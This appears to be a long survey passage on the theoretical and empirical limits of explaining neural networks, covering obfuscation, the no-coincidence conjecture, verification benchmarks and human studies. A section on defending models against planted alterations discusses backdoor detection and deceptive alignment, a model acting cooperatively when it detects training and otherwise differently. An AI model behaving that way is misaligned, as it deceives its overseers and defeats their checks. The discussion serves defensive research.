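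Wu and colleagues' inputs follow a known formula, but no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that we have to learn about such inputs from samples. It argues that this is safe because nobody has optimised the world to fool us, whereas training may have produced a model that fools us.

### Explanations that nobody can read

The center doesn't expect people to understand these explanations, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network and read only by an algorithm. The published summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the matching sampling principle could still provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, one tied to practical value.

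Merry and colleagues' definition allows the audience of an explanation to be an algorithm. But an explanation in the center's sense would have to make it possible to answer many questions about the network with no more computation than sampling takes, which the network's weights alone do not. One can test this without asking anyone whether they feel they understand.

But an accurate estimate doesn't show that anyone has found an algorithm inside the network, because cumulant propagation works best on networks that have learned nothing and so have no algorithm to find. The better measure is how much an argument about a particular network improves on the estimate we would make without it. In the pair-checking network, for example, each relation somebody pointed out brought the estimate closer to the true approval rate.

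An auditor could ask how often changing only the postcode would change the bank's decision. If the answer were one applicant in a million, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no such case, but a good estimator might detect the effect. The auditor would then know that the network uses the postcode, but not how or for which applicants, so a refused applicant would still not know why they were refused.

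## Can a network work and still have no explanation that can be found?

An auditor who can't work out how a network uses the postcode could be facing any of three obstacles.

- There may be no short explanation. If a network has memorised the results of a million coin tosses, no account that reproduces them can be much shorter than the list.
- A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. Suppose a network takes two whole numbers greater than 1 and approves them only if their product is N, a particular number with 600 digits. If N is the product of two primes, naming the primes explains everything the network does. Anyone can check this explanation quickly, but nobody knows how to find the primes from N in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.
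- The explanation may be easy to find for somebody who can see inside the network and out of reach for everybody else.

### Simple inside, random outside

A pseudorandom function is a program with a secret key K, which might be 128 random bits. Anyone who has K can quickly compute the output f_K(x) for any input x. Someone who can only query the function can't distinguish it in polynomial time from one whose outputs come from coin tosses. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed in 1986 how to build such functions from simpler cryptographic ingredients. All of this depends on the unproven assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

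So no fast algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from queries. Suppose a fast algorithm could correctly predict 60% of the yes/no outputs on new inputs. We could run it on an unknown function and check a few hundred predictions. About 60% would be right if the function were pseudorandom, but only about half if its outputs were coin tosses, so we could tell the two apart, which the definition rules out. Extracting a surrogate by queries fails for the same reason.

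Suppose the bank picks customers for spot checks by applying a pseudorandom function to their account numbers. A customer who sees thousands of these decisions can't predict the next one, but an employee who has the code and the key can give a complete explanation in a few lines. A function can therefore be hard to learn from examples yet easy to explain for someone who knows how it is computed.

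### Scrambled programs

The employee's advantage depends on being able to read the code. An obfuscator is an algorithm that rewrites a program to make its code hard to understand without changing its outputs. The most demanding definition, virtual black-box obfuscation, requires that anything someone can efficiently compute from the obfuscated code, they could also compute with query access alone.

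Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses a pair of programs. Program A returns a secret word if it gets a secret password, and otherwise returns nothing. Program B takes the code of another program, runs it on the password and outputs "yes" if the secret word comes back. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can feed A to B and get a "yes". With only query access, they would have no code to feed to B and would have to guess the password, so they couldn't tell A from a program that never returns anything.

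Code can therefore reveal something that queries can't, but only for some programs, and the ones in the proof are contrived. The theorem gives no general method for understanding scrambled code.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell in polynomial time which of them a scrambled version came from. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai that relies on well-studied assumptions.

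For the bank's two-out-of-three rule, an obfuscator could output the table of all eight decisions. The network that adds features and the network that checks pairs produce the same table, so we can't tell from it which mechanism was used. With 100 features the table would be far too long, so the obfuscator uses cryptography to scramble the network instead. If we pick one of two equivalent networks at random and scramble it this way, no efficient method can identify which one we picked much more than half of the time.

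Therefore, no method that runs in a practical amount of time can always recover the readable program that a network came from. It could still describe the scrambled network's own steps correctly, but that description is the full trace again, which is faithful but useless. Scrambling also doesn't hide anything that queries reveal, so an auditor can still change an applicant's postcode and see whether the decision changes.

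### Does every surprising behaviour have a reason?

A scrambled program has a short explanation because somebody wrote a readable version first. Training a network doesn't start from a readable program, so the network's behaviour might have no explanation to find.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are in a certain sense more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but can prove this only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

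In 2025, Eric Neyman proposed the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a precise version of the no-coincidence principle, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, Boolean circuits whose gates never map two different inputs to the same output. Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

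A random circuit has n² layers. Each layer sends the 3n bits through n gates in a random arrangement, and each gate is a random choice from the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of none is about e^(−1024), less than one in 10⁴⁴⁰. Some circuits produce no such outputs for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

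The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that

- for every C with the property, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C, and
- for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no π at all.

The advice serves as an explanation, such as "this circuit flips every bit", but it doesn't have to be a proof. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits alone and thoroughly mix the other 2n. We expect only one case in which zeros lead to zeros, and about 37% of these circuits have no such case, so they have the property by luck. V has to accept them too, but the only available advice may be that the first n bits don't change. If so, the same advice also works for the other 63%, which lack the property.

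If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. This is because any model that approves or refuses applicants described by n bits can be turned into a reversible circuit. The circuit reads an applicant from its first n bits, leaves everything unchanged if the model approves, and flips the last n bits if the model refuses. An input ending in n zeros then produces an output ending in n zeros exactly when the model approves the applicant. The circuit therefore has the property if and only if the model approves nobody, and deciding whether a model approves nobody is coNP-complete.

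Neyman first tried a simpler property, that a circuit outputs 1 for every input. This didn't work, because V could test a few random inputs and ignore the advice. Also, many natural kinds of random circuit give the same output for every input, so the property isn't surprising.

### What would the conjecture show?

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, write that the conjecture, if true, would be evidence that rare behaviours leave detectable structure, which makes interpretability feasible. If it is false, they would expect AI models to contain inscrutable circuits.

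Both inferences are weaker than they sound. Even if the conjecture is true and good advice exists, there may be no way to find it. For a scrambled circuit, the advice could consist of the original circuit, an explanation of that circuit, and the random choices used to scramble it. V could then repeat the scrambling and compare the result with the circuit it was given. Neyman also notes that V might accept advice that doesn't describe any structure in the circuit. The conjecture is false if every verifier that rejects 99% of random circuits misses at least one circuit with the property, but the missed circuits could be very rare and unlike any that training produces.

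The Alignment Research Center has more at stake because its heuristic estimators need explanations. The center says that if the conjecture is false, it may lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

Nobody has settled the question, and AISI lists proving the conjecture as an open problem. Neyman suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because one can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. In informal experiments Neyman describes, small circuits with the property had such obvious structure that one could see at a glance why they had it. This is weak evidence about large circuits, which have more room for complicated structure.

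*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* instead varies the statement itself, starting from a version in which the 99% refers only to random circuits without the property. It proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, this version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replies that this version is equivalent to the original if the share of random circuits with the property tends to zero, which he thinks very likely. If the share did not tend to zero, he says, the property would not be an outrageous coincidence, and he would abandon the conjecture.

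Dunbar and Aaronson move the question to neural networks with random weights. They first need networks that behave like random functions, so that outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. If two inputs produce uncorrelated signals at one layer of a very wide network, the correlation at the next layer is

(mean of σ)² / (mean of σ²),

where σ is the activation function and both means are over a standard normal input. For ReLU this is 1/π, or 0.32. It rises to 0.49 after another layer and 0.60 after a third, so the network treats different inputs more and more alike. If the mean of σ is zero, as for the function tanh or a suitably shifted ReLU, correlations shrink towards zero instead. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that nonlinear functions with zero mean are exactly the ones that work, using an approximation for wide networks.

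They then conjecture that a verifier exists for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs, where the property is that no input makes all n outputs negative. As stated, this property isn't rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs makes all outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have the property. No verifier can accept advice for all of these and also reject 99% of random networks. The property would be rare if it involved only half of the outputs.

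Even a repaired version of the conjecture for networks would have a weaker basis than the one for circuits. The dependence between a random circuit's outputs is exponentially small, but for networks Dunbar and Aaronson show only that it shrinks polynomially with width. They take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

### Defending a model without fully explaining it

Someone who relies on a network may not need to explain all of it, only to know whether to trust its output on the input at hand. Christiano and colleagues study this with a game in which a model f may have been replaced by an altered model f*, both from a class F. The two models disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, including an input x* that is drawn at random after f is fixed. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which. The defender can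 see the model's full description and draw random examples of its behaviour. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever f and f* are.

It matters that x* is random. If the attacker could choose it, the two cases could look exactly alike, even for very simple classes.

A narrow class allows few alterations. If all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally likely, replacing one of the five threshold rules with another changes the decision for at least one applicant in eight. In the class of all 256 functions, somebody could change the decision for a single kind of applicant without making the function look unusual.

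The VC dimension d captures this difference. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve is 1 − Θ(d·ε), or 1/2 if that is higher, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". With d = 20 and ε = 1/10,000, the constants in their proof give a guaranteed confidence of 97%, and no defender can guarantee more than about 99.9%.

1. Draw 2,000 random inputs and label them with the model. With probability at least 80%, none of these labels has been altered.
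2. Use these examples to predict the label of the input in question, assuming only that the true function is in F.
3. Repeat this many times with new examples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject the model's output if it differs from the vote.

The prediction step can take exponential time. If F is efficiently PAC learnable, a fast learner can replace it, so efficient learnability implies efficient defendability. (Efficient defence means that the defender runs in polynomial time and succeeds whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial.)

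The converse fails, at least if programs share a source of random bits called a random oracle. No fast algorithm can learn a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs all come from this source. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of the inputs, so a small alteration is impossible and the defender can always accept. Christiano and colleagues also give a version in which each function may have an exception at one input. Small alterations are then possible, but the defender can read the exception in the function's description. They conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the random oracle.

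Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has at most 100 leaves. A leaf that takes 11 or more questions to reach receives at most one input in 2,048, so at most 5% of inputs end up that deep. If the original and altered trees disagree on an input, they also disagree on every other input that follows the same two paths. If both paths had ten questions or fewer, the trees would disagree on at least one input in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An alteration that affects fewer inputs than this must therefore involve a long path in one of the trees, and that tree is rarely the original. The defender counts the questions on the input's path through the tree it is given and rejects if there are 11 or more.

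This defence needs only a single run of the tree and no examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it uses how the model computes its output, not just what the output is. Such defences can be hard to design. In Boolean formulas, looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs does not always detect an alteration. Thomas Read found an altered formula in which no gate receives such a combination, and the anomaly shows up only after one rewrites the formula.

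| Class | Can a fast algorithm learn it from random examples? | Is there a fast defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Small decision trees, uniform inputs | Unknown (yes with queries) | Yes |
| Random functions, with a random oracle | No | Yes |
| Boolean circuits of logarithmic depth | No, under a cryptographic assumption | Unknown |
| All Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under cryptographic assumptions | No, under cryptographic assumptions |

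The last row reflects a general result that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect certain planted behaviours, even with full access to the model.

AISI lists as a central open problem whether some natural class is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. The random functions are too artificial to count, and someone may still find a fast learning algorithm for decision trees. Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate. An answer would show whether access to a model's internals can make up for being unable to learn its behaviour when the model comes from a natural class.

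### Would training produce such networks?

One might expect trained networks never to be as hard to explain as the cases cryptographers design to be hard, because gradient descent only adjusts weights to fit examples.

Fast training cannot turn examples of a secure pseudorandom function into a network that predicts the function on new inputs, because training is itself a learning algorithm and no fast algorithm can learn such a function. A network can still compute the function if an engineer who knows the key sets the weights by hand.

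This argument covers only what a network computes. A function that is easy to learn can still have a tangled implementation, much as a scrambled program can compute a simple rule. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, but find it much more plausible that it produces networks obfuscated in an informal sense. No known theorem rules out such networks for gradient descent. But a network that researchers have failed to explain isn't necessarily hard to explain, because a better method might succeed.

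Christiano and colleagues are interested in defendability because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves cooperatively when it detects signs of training and differently otherwise. The analogy with their game is imperfect because where such a model misbehaves depends on its architecture and training data, not on a random draw. Relearning the function from examples may also be a poor defence, because a similar learning process produced the problem. A mechanistic defence might do better if it could identify the part of the network that detects training.

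A record of training could also help the defender. In the cryptographic hard case, a defender who knew the original secret key could easily detect the alteration. Nobody has shown that a training record would be as useful as the key.

AISI also raises the possibility that a network might consist of a small circuit we understand, which calls subprocesses we don't. Most encryption techniques need large circuits, so AISI asks whether the hardness results for detecting planted behaviour would still hold for such a network.

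## Do trained networks and human readers meet the theorems' assumptions?

The hardness results assume a worst-case network, while many guarantees rely on convenient assumptions, such as that activations represent conditions linearly or that inputs come from one fixed distribution. Nearly all of the theory assumes that the reader interprets every part of an explanation correctly.

### Hard problems that are often easy

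Barceló and colleagues proved their hardness results by turning logical formulas into networks. Deciding whether some assignment makes a formula true, called satisfiability or SAT, is the standard NP-complete problem, but SAT solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware and software testing that have millions of variables. A solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values this forces, often thousands of them in formulas from engineering. If it reaches a contradiction, it adds a rule that excludes the combination of values responsible.

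Formulas without helpful structure can be too hard for a solver at a much smaller size. The claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes without sharing is plainly false and takes only 380 variables to write. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning basic solvers use needs exponentially many steps to refute such claims.

Neural network verifiers also benefit from structure. Once we know which ReLU units are active, the network is a linear function and easy to check. A network with 1,000 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active units, but a verifier can rule out most of them by computing the range of values each unit can take.

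To verify that income and savings suffice for approval by the bank's pair-checking network, we fix both at 1. The income-savings unit then outputs 1 and the other two units output at least 0, so the total is at least 1. The network approves if the total exceeds 0.4, so the claim is true, and we didn't have to try different values for the guarantor. If we fix only income, the total can range from 0 to 3, so we can't yet tell whether it always exceeds 0.4. The verifier then splits the problem, for instance into applicants with and without savings, and computes the ranges again for each part, a method called branch and bound.

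Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. A verifier solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved |
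|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice obeys a rule over a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16 (photos) | 138 million | Label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet ResNet (photos) | 3.6 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers (small photos) | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 123 of 200 |
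| Traffic signs, with weights of 1 or −1 | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes to all pixels | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

Verifying the aircraft networks originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve every problem within about two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but the transformers were harder to verify, partly because their benchmark excludes problems that a simple method could solve. Attention also multiplies values that all depend on the input, which makes the ranges of the products harder to bound tightly.

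Difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function. One benchmark uses ReLUSplitter, a tool that rewrites a network into an equivalent one where more units can switch on or off within the region being checked. The winner solved all 120 problems, while a simple verifier without branch and bound solved 52.

Verification can take a long time even for networks trained to be easy to verify. In tests on 60,000 properties of six such image classifiers, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of them within 1,000 seconds. Widening the network raised this share from 6.6% to 14.3% for one kind of classifier but made no difference for another.

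A verifier's answer can also be wrong. ACT, another tool in the competition, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. But this benchmark contains almost no false properties, so it can't show whether a tool reports proofs too readily, and ACT received ten penalties for answers on other benchmarks. The winner received one penalty, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, received none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal is to require proofs that others can check.

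These results show that worst-case hardness need not prevent verification of trained networks, but the benchmarks test easier properties than most definitions of explanation require. A sufficient reason must hold whatever values the other features take, while most image benchmarks allow only tiny changes to the input. Finding a minimal reason also takes one check for each of VGG16's 150,528 input values, or about 42 hours per decision at one second per check. None of the benchmarks involves finding a minimum sufficient reason, which is harder still.

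### Can we read variables off linearly?

Boix-Adserà's distillation theorem requires that a linear function of the network's activations equal 1 if an input satisfies certain conditions and 0 otherwise. The broader linear representation hypothesis states, in its strong form, that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction in activation space, and in its weak form, that some features do.

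Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, find support for the weak form because linear classifiers can detect many concepts from a model's activations, and adding a direction to the activations can change the model's behaviour in the expected way. But they also list many nonlinear representations and regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation, not a universal law. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

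The theorem's assumption may fail even if a linear classifier detects a concept perfectly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. Suppose a model stores the day only as one of seven evenly spaced points on such a circle. A linear function that measures how far a point lies in Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the other days, so a cutoff of 0.8 picks out Monday without error. But no linear function gives 1 for Monday and 0 for the other six days, because a linear function that is 0 at three points of a circle is 0 everywhere in the circle's plane.

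The survey also points out that evidence about one feature doesn't carry over to another. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness each take up several dimensions. Other work had found a single direction that controls refusal, but Barez and colleagues note that this direction need not capture everything about how a model represents refusal.

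*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model stores features linearly from the claim that a linear function can read them out. The distillation theorem requires the second claim. The paper proves that both claims can hold for a model that stores exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, so linearity alone doesn't imply that there are few features to explain.

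Someone who doubts the linearity assumption can still run the distillation algorithm and test the resulting tree against the network on random inputs.

### Transformers with few connections

Small circuits are easier to find and read than large ones, but ordinary training doesn't favour them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

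They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed all other components at their average values. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

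One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 components and 9 connections and works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two signals from the opening mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

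Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. This explanation predicts that the model will fail on long lists, because the extra text dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues found this failure both in the model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted errors outside the examples used to find it, which an imitation fitted to those examples might not do.

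When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail because the circuits seemed simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day of work.

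*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to match the internal computations of ordinary ones, so that the sparse model could serve as an explanation. They describe these results as preliminary. A sparse model used this way would need the same checks as other replacement networks.

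### How many prompts can researchers explain?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced the multilayer perceptrons of Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoders and traced which features influenced the output for a given prompt. They estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even their successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

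This figure is hard to compare with any theorem because it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they judged satisfactory. A formal definition would fix the distribution of prompts and the permitted error in advance.

### Text is not a list of yes/no features

A bank's chatbot reads messages instead of three yes/no features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all to prove that a property always holds, since the property could fail on just one message.

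The paper concludes that verification needs a structured set of inputs, such as one that a finite automaton can describe. For example, the bank could consider only messages of the form "I missed my payment in [month] and owe [amount]". With 12 months and 1,000 amounts, it would have to check 12,000 messages. The guarantee would not cover messages phrased differently.

Uniform distributions make little sense for text, because a random string of tokens is almost always gibberish. Words also aren't independent, since grammar and meaning affect which ones appear together. If we replace the words outside a sufficient reason with random ones, we mostly test how the model responds to nonsense.

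One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests a small network that classifies sentences represented as numbers. Its creators generated paraphrases of each sentence, used a language model to convert each paraphrase into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained all the results. The verifier must determine whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 problems, and in 662 of them the network misclassified at least one point. But such a point may not correspond to any sentence. A proof also covers only the small network, not the language model that converted the sentences.

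### Long outputs and shifted data

Most of the theorems concern a single decision, while a chatbot writes hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. A surrogate that predicts each token correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, predicts a whole 500-token answer correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. We can apply the theorems by asking a yes/no question about the whole answer, such as whether it promises the customer a loan, but an explanation of that decision may leave out nearly everything else in the answer.

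A guarantee for one distribution of inputs can also become weak when the inputs change. Suppose a surrogate has error ε on last year's applicants. If no kind of applicant is more than c times as common this year, its error is now at most

c·ε.

For example, suppose 2% of last year's applicants came from a new housing estate, and the surrogate was wrong about half of them and right about everyone else, so its error was 1%. If 30% of applicants now come from the estate, c is 15 and the error rises to 15%, the most the bound allows. If a kind of applicant appears that last year's data didn't contain, no finite c exists and the bound is useless.

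Verifiers can handle some shifts without assuming a distribution. Another competition benchmark joins a handwritten-digit classifier to a network that generates slanted versions of an image. The verifier has to prove that the classifier is right for every slant in a range, or find a counterexample. The winner found proofs in 64 of 72 cases and counterexamples in the other eight. The proofs cover only the distortions that the generator can produce, so someone has to know in advance what kind of shift to expect.

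*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes to extend findings about how a network processes one input to a bounded neighbourhood of that input. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious programme based on renormalisation, which physicists use to describe a system at different levels of detail. For example, a physicist might replace blocks of atoms with their averages and work out which discarded details still matter at the larger scale. For a network, this would mean merging fine-grained features into coarser ones and bounding the effect of what was left out.

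Such a bound would address the problem Gross and colleagues met in their compact proofs, where small errors could add up in the worst case. But Greenspan and colleagues present a research agenda, not a theorem. They aim for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" of when one can ignore the fine details, and they haven't settled which notion of scale suits a neural network, as distance or energy does in physics.

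### Do better explanations help people predict a model?

We can often make sure that a computer program reads every part of an explanation correctly, but we have to find out by experiment whether people do. The experiments below date from before 2022 and used small models.

In 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested their anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw some of a model's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new inputs, with the option to answer "I don't know". Their predictions were faster and more often correct with anchors than with linear explanations or no explanations. This supports the idea that a formal property of explanations, in this case high precision, can help people.

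Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a stricter design with 32 undergraduates and over 2,100 predictions. Participants had to predict a model's decision on every input, before and after seeing explanations. The model was right on half the inputs and wrong on the other half, so nobody could do well by guessing the correct label. Of the five explanation methods tested, only LIME clearly helped people predict decisions on new inputs, and only for tables of data, not for text. A method based on similar examples helped people predict how a decision would change if the input changed. The study found no clear evidence that anchors helped with either task.

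The two results on anchors are compatible. An anchor applies only to inputs that share its features, so it helps people who can decline to make predictions about other inputs. People who have to predict every decision also need explanations that cover most inputs, which high precision doesn't guarantee.

Shorter explanations are easier to use, but the type of complexity also matters. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, recruited about 900 people online to apply sets of rules, for instance about the food preferences of imaginary aliens. People took longer with larger sets of rules. Rules that defined a new concept and then used it slowed them down even more, while repeating the same features had less effect. A measure that only counts features or rules would not capture this difference.

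Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model's advice more closely, and it made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

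The displayed weights explained a very simple model completely and correctly, so a fault in the explanation can't account for the failure to notice mistakes. The bank could give a loan officer a perfect account of its model and still make the officer less likely to catch a wrong refusal. Researchers need separate experiments to test whether an explanation helps people predict a model and whether it helps them correct it.

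### Assumptions and evidence

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against | Not searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks are as hard to analyse as the worst case | The winning verifier left 77 of 200 problems on tiny transformers unsolved | It solved 94% of all problems, including 18 of 18 on VGG16 | Recent studies of SAT solvers |
| A linear function can read out each variable | Linear classifiers detect many concepts | Days of the week on a circle; refusal and truthfulness may take several dimensions | – |
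| Behaviours have small circuits | Circuits about 16 times smaller in weight-sparse transformers | Worse predictions for a given number of weights; about a quarter of prompts explained in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Later figures for circuit tracing |
| Features are independent and uniformly distributed | None found for text | Grammar and meaning tie words together | – |
| Inputs come from one fixed distribution | None found | The bracket circuit fails on longer lists | How well explanations of language models hold up on shifted data |
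| The recipient reads the explanation correctly | Anchors helped 26 students who could decline to answer | Anchors did not clearly help 32 students who had to answer; visible weights hid large mistakes | Studies with people since 2022 |
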